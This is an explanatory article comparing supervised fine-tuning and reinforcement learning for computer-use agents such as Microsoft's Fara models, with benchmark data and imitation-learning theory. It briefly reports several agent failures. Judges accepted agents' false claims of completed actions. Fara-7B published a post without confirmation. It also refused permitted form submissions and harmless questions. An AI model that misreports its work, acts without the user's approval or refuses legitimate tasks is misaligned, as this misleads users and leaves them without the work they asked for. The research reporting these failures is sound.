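# Training computer-use agents: supervised fine-tuning on successful demonstrations versus reinforcement learning in sandboxes

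## How computer-use agents work and how they are trained

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives a screenshot, outputs an action such as a click, a keystroke or a scroll, and repeats this until the task ends. Because it needs no special connection to a program, the same agent can in principle fill in a form, sort an inbox or rent a car, even with software that wasn't designed for agents. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a neural network that handles images and text, and train it further on computer tasks.

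That further training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce successful recorded runs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself in live software, and training makes the behaviour that earned a good score more likely.

### One hotel booking

A computer-use agent works in what developers call an observe-think-act loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room in Lisbon for two guests, for the nights of 12 and 13 March, at no more than €120 a night. The agent receives a screenshot of a booking site's front page. It writes a short thought, noting that the destination field is empty, and then an action, which is a click at that field's pixel coordinates. The browser carries out the click, and the agent receives a new screenshot with a cursor in the field. It then types "Lisbon". The agent goes on to set the dates and guest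 count, run the search, filter by price, scroll through the hotels and open one hotel's page, with a new screenshot, thought and action for each step.

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Microsoft Research agent that works this way in a web browser, seeing pages only through screenshots. According to Microsoft Research's release post, also titled *Fara-7B*, the model receives the user's messages, all of its earlier actions and the latest three screenshots at each step. It therefore loses a price that was on screen ten steps ago unless the text happens to include it.

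The agent chooses its next action using a *policy*, π(aₜ | g, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of action a at step t, given the goal g, the observations o so far and the earlier actions. For a computer-use agent, the policy is the model itself. The model usually samples an action from these probabilities, so two attempts at the same booking can go differently.

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: observations, thoughts and actions in order. The number of steps in a task is its *horizon*, T. When Awadallah and colleagues had a system of several cooperating models attempt tasks on real websites, successful runs averaged about five or six actions for tasks the researchers had generated by exploring randomly sampled pages, 28.2 for hotel bookings, and 50.6 for shopping lists of three to seven items.

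Near the end of the booking, the agent reaches a button marked "Reserve". This is a *critical point*, a step where the agent should get the user's permission before proceeding, because the next click spends money, hands over personal data or is hard to undo. When Microsoft researchers collected data for Fara-7B, they never let a run continue past a critical point without permission. They acknowledge that the model therefore has no examples of what comes after these points and may behave unexpectedly there.

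### Sandboxes and live websites

A *sandbox* avoids this problem. It is isolated software that developers can reset, such as a replica of a booking site with its own database, where an agent can press "Reserve" any number of times without charging anyone. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built one such replica, EchoStay. Its listings, hosts and reviews come from a public dataset of real Airbnb listings, according to Microsoft Research's companion post, also titled *Echoverse*. The successful runs they collected in EchoStay averaged 33.8 actions.

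A "live" sandbox is one that is running. A click changes the page and may change the database behind it, but the software has no connection to the public web. A "live" website is a real site, where a booking sends a reservation to an actual hotel. Rooms on a real site can sell out between attempts, and many sites block automated visitors. In EchoStay, developers restore the same database before every attempt, so every run starts with the same rooms and prices.

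The sandbox also makes it easier to tell whether the agent succeeded. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether a trajectory completed its task. EchoStay's verifier checks whether the run's changes to the database include the required booking. A language model does the final comparison, but it receives only those changes, the task and the expected result, not the agent's account of what it did. An outsider cannot query a live website's database, so a second model has to judge from screenshots and text. Pandya and colleagues say such judges typically err by accepting an agent's confident claim to have completed an action that never took effect.

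### The two methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a fixed set of *demonstrations*, which are trajectories produced by a person or a stronger system. Researchers in robotics and control call this behavioural cloning. Training cuts each demonstration into steps. For step 12 of the hotel booking, the model receives the task, the record of steps 1 to 11 and the recent screenshots, and has to predict the demonstrator's thought and action. Training lowers −log π(recorded thought and action | context), added up over the steps. This gives the model detailed feedback at every step, but the feedback measures resemblance to the recording, so a click on an equally good hotel counts as a mistake. The model also trains only on situations the demonstrator reached. If the demonstrator never opened the calendar at the wrong month, the model never practises getting back from it.

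Reinforcement learning requires tasks, software in which to attempt them, and a verifier, but no recorded answers. The model makes several attempts, called *rollouts*, at the same booking. In one it reserves the right room, in another it picks the wrong dates, and in a third it clicks around in the calendar until it runs out of steps. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the update makes actions from the better attempts more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. The aim is to maximise E[R(τ)], the average reward R over trajectories τ that the current policy produces. A single reward for thirty-odd actions gives little information about each one, and some developers add scores for individual steps. But because the reward depends on the result, the model can book the right room by any sequence of actions. The designers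 choose the tasks and the opening screen, and from then on the policy's own actions determine which situations it learns from. A model that often opens the wrong month will encounter that mistake repeatedly during training, and the attempts that recover from it can earn a reward.

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first and then RL. If every rollout of a task fails, RL has no success to reinforce, so Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned their model on demonstrations before training it with RL on its own attempts. Sandboxes can also supply data for supervised fine-tuning. To train the successor to Fara-7B, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara1.5*) had a stronger model carry out tasks in six sandboxes and used its successful runs as demonstrations. Another method falls between supervised fine-tuning and RL, with a teacher supplying the right action in situations that the agent itself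 has reached.

### What Microsoft said, and what it has published since

Microsoft Research released Fara-7B on 24 November 2025. In its own post, it described the model as trained "purely using supervised fine-tuning" and expected stronger models from RL "on live and sandboxed environments", which leaves room for training on real websites as well as in replicas. VentureBeat reported that the model had learned from static datasets and that Microsoft was exploring RL in "live, sandboxed environments", a paraphrase that could be read as meaning sandboxes only.

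Fara-7B's training data can fairly be called static, even though its 145,000 trajectories came from runs on real, changing websites. The model trained on recordings of those runs, so nothing it output during training could change the next screenshot.

Microsoft researchers have since published RL results from both live websites and sandboxes. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from Microsoft and two American universities, used RL to train an open 8-billion-parameter model on live public websites. The model's success rate on sites absent from the training tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. On 30 July 2026, Microsoft Research announced Echoverse, in which Pandya and colleagues used RL to train a 9-billion-parameter model in five sandboxes. Its score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The announcement gives the final score as 69%, which is closer to the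 run's peak than to where the score settled.

Pandya and colleagues argue that the live web is unfit for RL because it cannot be reset, blocks heavy automated traffic and offers no trustworthy reward. But Bai and colleagues trained on it, using a language model to write the marking criteria, and got a substantial gain. The kind of task probably explains much of this difference. Looking up a product code, one of the examples in *WebGym*, doesn't change the website, so an agent can do it a thousand times without harm, whereas nobody could train an agent to complete hotel bookings that way.

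Neither of these RL-trained models is a Fara release. Fara1.5, released in 2026 in three sizes, still relies on supervised fine-tuning, and its developers describe the teacher model's performance as an upper bound for that set-up. The direction Microsoft named in November 2025 has therefore produced research results but has not yet replaced imitation in the Fara line. Microsoft's work on artificial training environments has continued since Echoverse. 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026) reported in November on a project by Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill that uses "fake computers" to teach computer use.

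### The benchmarks

Comparisons of training methods often use three public tests, one for the desktop and two for the web. The reliability of their scores varies considerably.

OSWorld tests agents on a whole desktop computer. Its 369 tasks involve web applications, desktop programs, files and work across several applications, and a script checks the final state of the machine to decide whether the agent succeeded. In the original paper, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model of the time completed 12.24%, according to Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for such agents. In July 2025, according to the project page, *OSWorld*, the developers repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Scores from before and after the repair are not strictly comparable.

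Agents have since scored well above the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list as of 7 August, shows Intelligence-Indeed Agent in first place with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, reached 86.0% in a single run with up to 100 steps. It is the closer match to the hotel example because it didn't use the accessibility tree (the structured description of a page that software provides for screen readers) or write code as an action. Anthropic's own launch figure was close to the official one, at 85.0%, according to LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified*. Other high scores have had less scrutiny. For example, Steel.dev ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first in its own list, using a score that Alibaba reported itself.

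High scores on OSWorld-Verified do not mean that agents have mastered desktop work. In June 2026, its developers released a harder test with longer tasks and software that changes while the agent works. In *OSWorld2.0*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps and scored 54.8% when partial credit was included. The official ranking has not been updated since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), so these results exclude models released over the summer.

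WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both test agents on live public websites. Most of their tasks involve finding information, because a benchmark cannot give agents real accounts or let them write to other people's accounts. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, while WebVoyager uses a smaller group of sites, including Apple, GitHub and the recipe site Allrecipes. In both, a language model judges success from screenshots and text. The highest figure on WebVoyager is 97.1%, for H Company's agent Surfer 2. It comes second-hand from the tracking site gentic.news, which listed it in June 2026, so it deserves some caution. On Online-Mind2Web, the GPT-5.4 system that produced the demonstrations for Fara1.5 scored 83.4% in tests by Awadallah and colleagues, the highest score in their May 2026 comparison. The same system scored 93.4% on WebVoyager. Newer models may well have scored higher.

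The automatic judges appear to be generous. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager by the benchmark's standard judge, but 62% when the browser company Browserbase had people check every task under the same settings. The way an agent connects to the web also affects its score. Pandya and colleagues ran the same model on WebVoyager twice, and it scored 66.5% through a hosted browser service that gets past blocks on automated visitors and 50.9% from an ordinary data centre. Two agents' scores can therefore differ by fifteen points because of their connections alone.

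## Training on successful demonstrations, step by step

Language models could be trained on the enormous amount of text already online, but no comparable collection of recorded computer use exists. Developers who want to fine-tune an agent on demonstrations must first produce them. They can pay people to record their screens, or have a stronger AI system attempt tasks and keep the attempts that worked. Microsoft took the second approach for both Fara releases. The Fara-7B pipeline (FaraGen) and its successor (FaraGen1.5) go through the same stages: propose tasks, attempt them, discard the failures, split the remaining trajectories into steps and train on each step.

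### Proposing and attempting tasks

FaraGen starts from web addresses, mostly from ClueWeb22, a public collection of web pages. For about 28% of the training tasks, the researchers picked addresses of a particular kind and had a language model turn each one into a request. A cinema listing, for example, became a request for two tickets to a film. Another 67% came from an agent that opened a random site, clicked around and revised its task as it went. Most of the rest are variations on existing tasks, with a different airline or different dates. Microsoft Research found that, without screening, up to 29% of the proposed tasks, such as a request to make a phone call, were impossible or impossible to check.

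For each task, an "Orchestrator" model then wrote a plan and checked progress after every action, while a "WebSurfer" model operated the browser. The WebSurfer received a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, and it chose page elements by number. The researchers later replaced each number with the coordinates of the element's centre so that Fara-7B could learn to imitate the clicks.

Unlike its teacher, Fara-7B has no accessibility tree and no Orchestrator, so it had to reproduce decisions based partly on information it would never receive. For the next version, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teacher's pair of agents with a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, called the solver, and gave it actions that mirror the student's. It also barred the solver from jumping straight to a result through a complicated web address, because a small model would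 struggle to compose such addresses and the run would contain no practice with the page itself. Fara1.5-9B still does this in one published example, where it opens LinkedIn at an address that already contains the search terms. The new solver completed 83% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 67% for the old system, so more of its attempts became usable data.

### Three checks on every run

If a failed run gets into the training data, the model is trained to imitate it. FaraGen1.5 therefore keeps a run only if it passes three separate checks by language models.

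- **Correctness.** On live websites, a model writes a marking scheme for the task and scores the run against it step by step. The run needs at least 0.8 out of 1. On Microsoft's replica websites, the check uses the site's own database or a reference answer.
- **Efficiency.** A judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates the run from 1 to 5. The run needs at least a 4, because a student that imitates redundant clicks will be slow even when it is correct.
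- **Critical points.** A judge works out where the solver should have consulted the user. The pipeline rejects any run that crossed a critical point without approval.

Fara-7B's three verifiers checked whether the run had succeeded. One compared the actions and final answer with the task, one scored the run against a marking scheme with the same 0.8 threshold, and one compared the answer with the most relevant screenshots. Microsoft Research reports that the verifiers agreed with human judgements 83.3% of the time. They accepted 16.7% of the runs that had failed and rejected 18.4% of those that had succeeded.

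Errors at that level contaminate the training data more when tasks are hard. Suppose the solver succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. If the same error rates held, the verifiers would keep about 16 of the successes and 13 of the 80 failures, so nearly half of the demonstrations kept would be failed runs. Awadallah and colleagues redesigned the verifiers to make them more reliable, but they don't report comparable error rates for the new ones in their paper.

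### From a run to a training signal

Each step of a surviving run, such as step 12 of the Lisbon booking, together with the record of what led up to it, becomes one training example. The model processes the example, including any click coordinates, as a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text or image.

Let z₁…zₙ be the tokens of one example. The loss is the cross-entropy:

L(θ) = − Σₖ mₖ · log π_θ(zₖ | z₁…zₖ₋₁)

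Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to the recorded token, given everything before it. The factor mₖ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the others. A recorded token that the model should learn adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss. Even a click one pixel to the left, which would usually press the same button, counts as an error because it contains a wrong token.

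The factors mₖ make up the *loss mask*. In Fara1.5, mₖ is 1 only for the thoughts and actions of the last three steps, whose screenshots are still in the input. Older thoughts and actions remain in the input as text but add nothing to the loss. Without this mask, the model would be trained to guess the coordinates of buttons on screenshots that are no longer in its input. The request and the screenshots also have a factor of 0, so the model is not trained to predict what a page will look like next.

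Training data can include more than complete runs. About 31% of Fara-7B's 1.8 million examples teach it to find a described element on a single screenshot, and smaller sets cover harmful requests and questions about what a page contains.

### What the filters leave behind

FaraGen produced 145,603 usable trajectories with about a million steps, for roughly $1 each. Microsoft Research based that price on a sample of 600 runs averaging about 19 steps and does not say whether it includes the cost of failed attempts. If it doesn't, a usable flight booking cost far more than $1, because the verifiers accepted only 3% of the attempts. The success rate varied widely with the kind of task:

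| Task type | Ended in an error | Verified as successful | Average actions when successful | Runs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, ClueWeb22 sites | 54% | 43% | 5.1 | 80,800 |
| Exploration, Tranco sites | 79% | 16% | 6.2 | 20,700 |
| Shopping, one item | 75% | 9% | 10.2 | 3,600 |
| Flights | 84% | 3% | 21.3 | 1,700 |
| Restaurants | 63% | 31% | 23.0 | 4,400 |
| Hotels | 79% | 13% | 28.2 | 3,600 |
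| Price comparison | 63% | 33% | 32.1 | 1,200 |
| Shopping lists, 3–7 items | 64% | 21% | 50.6 | 1,700 |

The two kinds of exploration task supplied about 70% of all the trajectories, and flights supplied less than 2%, partly because flight attempts succeeded much less often. Dividing the number of runs kept by the success rate suggests roughly 57,000 flight attempts. That is 30% of the equivalent figure for ClueWeb22 exploration, but the flight attempts produced only about a fiftieth as many usable runs.

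Task length explains only part of this. Price comparisons took 32 actions on average but still passed a third of the time, twice as often as the six-action tasks on sites from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. For every task type in the table, more than half of the attempts ended in an error before the solver finished. When the researchers ran the browser through Browserbase's hosted service, the success rate rose from 3% to 11% for flights and from 9% to 35% for single-item shopping. The filters therefore favour short tasks and websites that work well with automated browsers.

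The imbalance is smaller in training because each step is a separate example. A 50-action shopping list provides ten times as many examples as a five-action lookup, and the researchers also repeated some of the longer runs. Exploration tasks still account for roughly half of the steps before any repetition.

### Mistakes and recoveries

Filtering for success doesn't remove every mistake. If the solver opens the wrong month, goes back and then books the right room, the run succeeds and stays in the data. Microsoft Research expected Fara-7B to benefit from such runs. When the Orchestrator detected that the WebSurfer was repeating itself, it changed the plan, and the next steps showed an agent trying to get out of a loop.

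Neither Fara paper reports how many recoveries survive filtering, but probably few do. Runs of five or six actions leave little room for a mistake and its correction. FaraGen also discarded runs in which the Orchestrator had flagged a loop more than three times in a row, which removed up to a quarter of the completed shopping-list runs. FaraGen1.5's efficiency check is probably stricter, since its judge checks for unnecessary actions such as opening the wrong page and coming back. A run with one quick correction may still score a 4, but a run with ten steps in the wrong menu probably won't.

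Even a recovery that stays in the training data has drawbacks. Neither paper describes masking out the wrong click, so training appears to make both the mistake and its correction more likely. The demonstrations also contain the teacher's mistakes, and a small student makes different ones. Awadallah and colleagues had a language model analyse the errors in each system's runs. Among the Online-Mind2Web runs that contained an error, it found clicks that missed their target in 46.8% of Fara1.5-9B's runs and 31.0% of the GPT-5.4 solver's. The 9B model thus has more misplaced clicks to recover from than its demonstrations would suggest.

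### Demonstrations by people

People can supply the demonstrations instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recruited annotators to record 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five. The recorded tasks averaged 18.6 steps, compared with 6.9 for Fara-7B's trajectories.

To turn the recordings into training data, software first merges the mouse and keyboard signals, which can number in the thousands for a single task, into clicks, drags and typed text. It then pairs each action with a screenshot. Just before a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a screenshot from that moment would show the model where to click. The software instead uses the last distinct frame from before the mouse began to move.

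Recordings of people contain no written thoughts, and a model trained only on screenshots and actions completed just 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screenshots before and after each recorded action, mark wrong or redundant steps, and write a thought for every step. Training ignores the marked steps, but later thoughts can point out the error and correct it, so the model can practise the correction without practising the mistake. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, which Wang and colleagues believe limits a model's ability to recover from errors.

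Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, the best result among open models at the time but well below current leaders. This result doesn't show what human demonstrations can achieve alone, because Claude wrote the thoughts and the 72B model also trained on 8,000 runs by a system built on OpenAI's o3. It also doesn't settle whether people or models make better demonstrators, because the Fara models work only in browsers and their developers did not test them on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The agents still had trouble recovering from mistakes. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped little, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to agents repeating themselves and failing to notice their own errors.

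### The teacher as a ceiling

The table compares the three sizes of Fara1.5 (Awadallah et al., June 2026) with Fara-7B and with the solver that produced Fara1.5's demonstrations. WebTailBench is Microsoft's own test, with tasks such as booking flights, applying for jobs and buying several items.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | WebTailBench v1.5, final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 73.5% | 24.1% |
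| Fara1.5-4B | 57.3% | 80.8% | 27.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 63.4% | 86.6% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3% | 89.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 solver | 83.4% | 93.4% | 57.4% |

Fara1.5-9B scored nearly twice as high as Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web. The two models differed in starting model, teacher, tasks and verifiers, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. The three sizes of Fara1.5 were trained on the same data, so comparing them gives a clearer measure of the effect of model size. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added 15 points on Online-Mind2Web, where each score has a margin of error of about four points.

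No student beat the solver on any of these tests. Awadallah and colleagues call the solver's score an "approximate upper bound" for this kind of training. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives each thought and action the same probability as its source in the data did. A student that copied the solver perfectly would only match its score, and imperfect copying will usually lower the score.

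Some of the teacher's abilities seem harder to copy than others. In the same error analysis, a common fault was an answer that contradicted what the agent had seen on screen. Among Online-Mind2Web runs with an error, this fault appeared in 15.2% of the solver's runs and 41.2% of those by both Fara1.5-27B and the 4B model. The larger student failed less often overall, but its runs with an error were just as likely to include this fault.

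The bound is only approximate because the filters change what the student copies. Let P(a | s) be the probability that the solver takes action a in situation s. Among the runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Actions that lead to success more often than average become more common in the filtered data. Suppose that on a page of hotels the solver sorts by price 60% of the time and always succeeds, and scrolls 40% of the time and always runs out of steps. The filter removes every run in which it scrolled, so a student that copies the remaining data perfectly will always sort and always succeed. Filtered imitation of this kind is a special case of the policy-gradient methods used in RL.

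A student can exceed its teacher when the teacher is inconsistent, the verifier is accurate and the student can copy the better behaviour. Such inconsistency is common. When Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models 16 times on OSWorld, with random sampling of actions switched off, it completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single attempt and 38.6% in at least one of the 16. Even a different system date could change the outcome. But if the teacher never completes a certain kind of task, filtering leaves no demonstrations of it for the student to copy. In Fara1.5, the students lost more in imitation than they gained from the filters.

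### Learning when to stop

The choice of demonstrations also determines how an agent behaves at critical points. To stop the WebSurfer at a critical point, FaraGen disabled every action except stopping, so that the WebSurfer would write a thought explaining why it could not continue. Fara-7B was then trained on these endings. When Microsoft Research tested it on replica websites, it stopped in time in 19 of 23 tasks. In two of the other four tasks it marked emails as read, in one it liked a post as the user had asked, and in one it published a post without confirmation.

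Fara-7B also stopped when it shouldn't have. Awadallah and colleagues later gave it online forms to complete, all the information it needed, and permission to submit them. It completed none of them. It refused nearly every form as a privacy risk, even with a new system prompt that explained when to proceed.

For Fara1.5, the researchers classified tasks by whether the user had authorised the irreversible action, fully specified the task and provided the required personal details. This gives eight combinations, each with its own correct behaviour. If a user names a room and dates but gives no personal details or permission, the agent should enter the dates, ask for the details, and ask for permission before submitting. If the user has given all the details and permission, it should submit without pausing.

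To produce examples, the solver filled in 133 real online forms while a second copy of GPT-5.4 played the user. This produced 8,505 verified runs, averaging 27.3 steps. The solver asked the user at least one question in 71% of them. A model trained on this data completed about 80% of the forms in the category where Fara-7B had scored zero. According to Awadallah and colleagues, the Fara1.5 models still stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did.

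### The case for imitation

Developers have considerable control over what a model imitates because they can see and edit every example. Microsoft Research, for instance, found that when its model was trained on too many examples of refusing harmful requests, it began to refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the best sushi restaurant in New York. The researchers settled on 3,149 refusals out of 1.8 million training examples.

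Because demonstrations give the model feedback at every step, it can learn a lot from a few thousand runs. Fara-7B trained on fewer than 4,000 runs each for hotels and flights, and on both it came within three points of an agent built on o3, which costs much more to run.

Supervised fine-tuning is stable because the dataset stays the same throughout training. In RL, a bad update can lead the model to produce worse attempts, which then become its next training data. Supervised fine-tuning also needs no running browsers once the demonstrations exist, and it takes a modest amount of compute for a project of this kind. Fara1.5-9B trained for about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 processors.

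Imitation can also compete with RL at the same model size. Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B started from the same open model, but Fara-7B learned by imitation without RL, while UI-TARS went through extensive RL. In Microsoft Research's tests, Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager and UI-TARS 66.4%. On Online-Mind2Web the scores were 34.1% and 31.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both models improved by similar amounts when allowed more steps, which surprised the researchers given the difference in training. The models also learned from different data, so these results can't isolate the effect of the training method, but they show that RL doesn't guarantee a better agent.

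## Why errors compound: the mathematical argument

The best-known theoretical objection to imitation learning is that one mistake can lead to others. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations has been trained only on screens that the demonstrator reached. If it clicks something the demonstrator would not have clicked, it may open a page that appears in none of the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those the agent encounters *covariate shift*, and the resulting build-up of mistakes *compounding error*.

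*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for these mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. The proof does not establish that a policy trained this way "cannot learn to recover from failures", as a later survey, *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), concludes. The squared growth also depends on how penalties are counted in a task. Later theorems range from no effect of task length to exponential growth, depending on their assumptions.

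### The quadratic bound

Suppose a teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. A *clone* is a policy trained on the teacher's runs by behavioural cloning. Tasks last T steps, and each step carries a penalty of up to 1. Let pₜ be the probability that the clone's choice differs from the teacher's at step t of a run by the teacher, and let ε be the average of pₜ over the T steps. A developer can estimate ε by testing the clone on demonstrations held back from training.

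Now let the clone act alone. Until it first departs from the teacher, it is in situations that the teacher would also have reached, so the probability that its first error comes at step t is at most pₜ. The proof assumes nothing about the clone's behaviour after that. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 each, or T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over every step where the first error could occur gives:

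extra cost ≤ Σₜ pₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ pₜ = T · Tε = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make its first error, and the other from the number of steps that error can spoil.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) works through the simplest case, where the clone errs with the same probability ε at every step. The first error then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. At an error rate of 2%, a clone that never recovers spoils about one step of a 10-step task on average and 18.8 steps of a 50-step task, so a task five times as long has about 18 times as many spoiled steps. The growth slows for very long tasks, since a clone can't spoil more than T steps of a T-step task.

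Errors can compound in driving because a car that leaves the road keeps losing time until it gets back. Ross and Bagnell tested their proposed remedies on a racing game and a Mario game.

### Tasks that only succeed or fail

A hotel booking scored only on its final result is different. A wrong date entered at step 5 costs no more than one entered at step 45. The cost of a first error is at most 1 wherever it occurs, and the same argument gives:

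extra failure rate ≤ Σₜ pₜ · 1 = Tε

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) combines both results in a single bound proportional to R · T · ε, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The bound is quadratic in T if each step can earn 1, since R = T, and linear if only the final result counts, since R = 1. In the second case, a clone that departs from its teacher at 0.2% of steps would lose at most 10 percentage points of success on 50-step tasks and 20 points on 100-step tasks.

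The linear bound applies to computer-use benchmarks that score a task as complete or incomplete. OSWorld2.0's partial credit is a little closer to Ross and Bagnell's setting, because an agent can lose several points from one early mistake.

Linear growth can still be severe, though ε is a pessimistic count of errors because it includes every departure from the teacher, even harmless ones.

### What recovery changes

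Suppose an agent has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose that an agent that has gone wrong gets back on the right track with probability r at each step. If qₜ is the probability of being on track after step t, then:

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε) · qₜ + r · (1 − qₜ)

The first term covers runs that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers runs that recovered. Over time, q settles at r / (r + ε). With ε = 2% and r = 20%, that is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%.

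| Steps taken | On track, no recovery | On track, r = 5% | On track, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 85% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 72% | 91% |
| 100 | 13% | 71% | 91% |
| 200 | 2% | 71% | 91% |

An agent's chance of success keeps falling as the task gets longer if it can't recover from errors, but levels off with even a modest recovery rate. The error rate is 2% in every column, so measuring only ε cannot distinguish these agents.

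The rates in this model are invented, and some of its assumptions are generous. It treats every mistake as reversible. If one mistake in ten is permanent, such as an email sent to the wrong person, the 91% falls to 84% after 50 steps and 63% after 200. Permanent mistakes make the result depend on length again, although it falls much more slowly. The model also ignores lost time. An agent with these rates needs about 56 steps on average to make 50 steps of progress, so a limit of 50 steps would cut off many runs that were going well.

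In another respect, the model may underestimate success because it spreads mistakes evenly across all tasks. Suppose instead that an agent makes mistakes on 20% of the steps in a tenth of its tasks, perhaps those with an unfamiliar type of calendar, and makes none in the rest. Its average error rate is still 2%, but it completes 90% of 50-step tasks even if it never recovers from a mistake.

The proof of the quadratic bound allows for r = 0 because it must cover the worst clone with a given ε. Other clones may be able to recover. A vision-language model may know from its earlier training what a "Back" button does, and some successful demonstrations include a wrong turn and its correction. But recovery takes place on screens that are rare in the demonstrations, so the training objective doesn't guarantee a high r.

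Theorists use a related quantity called *recoverability*, which Foster and colleagues define as the largest loss in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over from then on. When this loss is small, it can replace one factor of T in the error bound for methods such as DAgger, in which the teacher corrects the agent during training. A small loss means that the teacher could recover from the mistake, but the clone might still be unable to.

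### When the square cannot be avoided

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes a clone with a given error rate, so it doesn't show whether a better learning method could use the same demonstrations to avoid the quadratic growth in errors. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning makes no errors on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example after a single demonstration.

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well any method could do with N demonstrations. They considered tasks with a finite number of situations, |S|, in which each step can earn a reward and the teacher's rule may change from one step to the next. In the worst case, every method loses at least an amount proportional to |S|T²/N. Behavioural cloning matches this limit when the teacher is consistent, so no other method can do fundamentally better across all such tasks. If tasks are twice as long, the learner needs four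 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

The limit comes from situations that the learner never encountered, where it doesn't know what the teacher would do or where each action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks in which a wrong guess in such a situation spoils all the remaining steps. This worst case remains even if the learner can ask the teacher questions during its own attempts.

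If the learner knows the result of every action in advance, the loss falls to at most a constant times the smaller of |S|T³ᐟ²/N and T√(|S|/N). A resettable sandbox gives developers something close to this knowledge, since they can try any action and observe the result.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) finds a similar advantage when later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of task length; it equals 50 when γ = 0.98. The paper's bound for cloning grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while its bound for GAIL grows only linearly. In GAIL, a second model is trained to distinguish the student's behaviour from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded when its behaviour is mistaken for the teacher's. GAIL needs a running environment but no further help from the teacher.

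Rajaraman and colleagues' limit is less alarming for computer-use agents than it looks, because it treats each situation as unrelated to every other. Under that premise, an agent could learn to use a booking calendar for March and still know nothing about the same calendar for April. Fine-tuning relies on a neural network to carry knowledge from one screen to similar ones. The theorem shows that imitation needs some assumption about how situations are related to escape quadratic growth, but it doesn't establish how well a particular network generalises.

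### When length drops out

Foster and colleagues replaced the unrelated situations with a general set of policies, Π, from which training selects one. They then studied the log loss, which developers already use for supervised fine-tuning.

The log loss has a useful property here. Adding up −log π(action) over all the steps of a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole run, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Training on individual steps therefore also fits the distribution of complete runs. For a consistent teacher, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

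extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and n is the number of demonstrated runs. T doesn't appear in the formula.

The crucial step in the proof is that the probability of teacher and clone disagreeing at least once in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. So if the clone disagrees with the teacher in few of the teacher's runs, it will also go wrong in few of its own.

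The classical bound remains correct, but it doesn't account for how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a clone copies its teacher perfectly in 99% of runs and errs at every step of the other 1%. Its average error rate is 1%, so on a 50-step task Tε allows the failure rate to rise by up to 50 percentage points. The actual rise is at most 1 point, because all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

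The result depends on both the type of reward and the type of policy. The table shows how the bounds for a consistent teacher grow with T:

| What earns the reward | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Final success or failure | No growth | T |
| Every step | T | T² |

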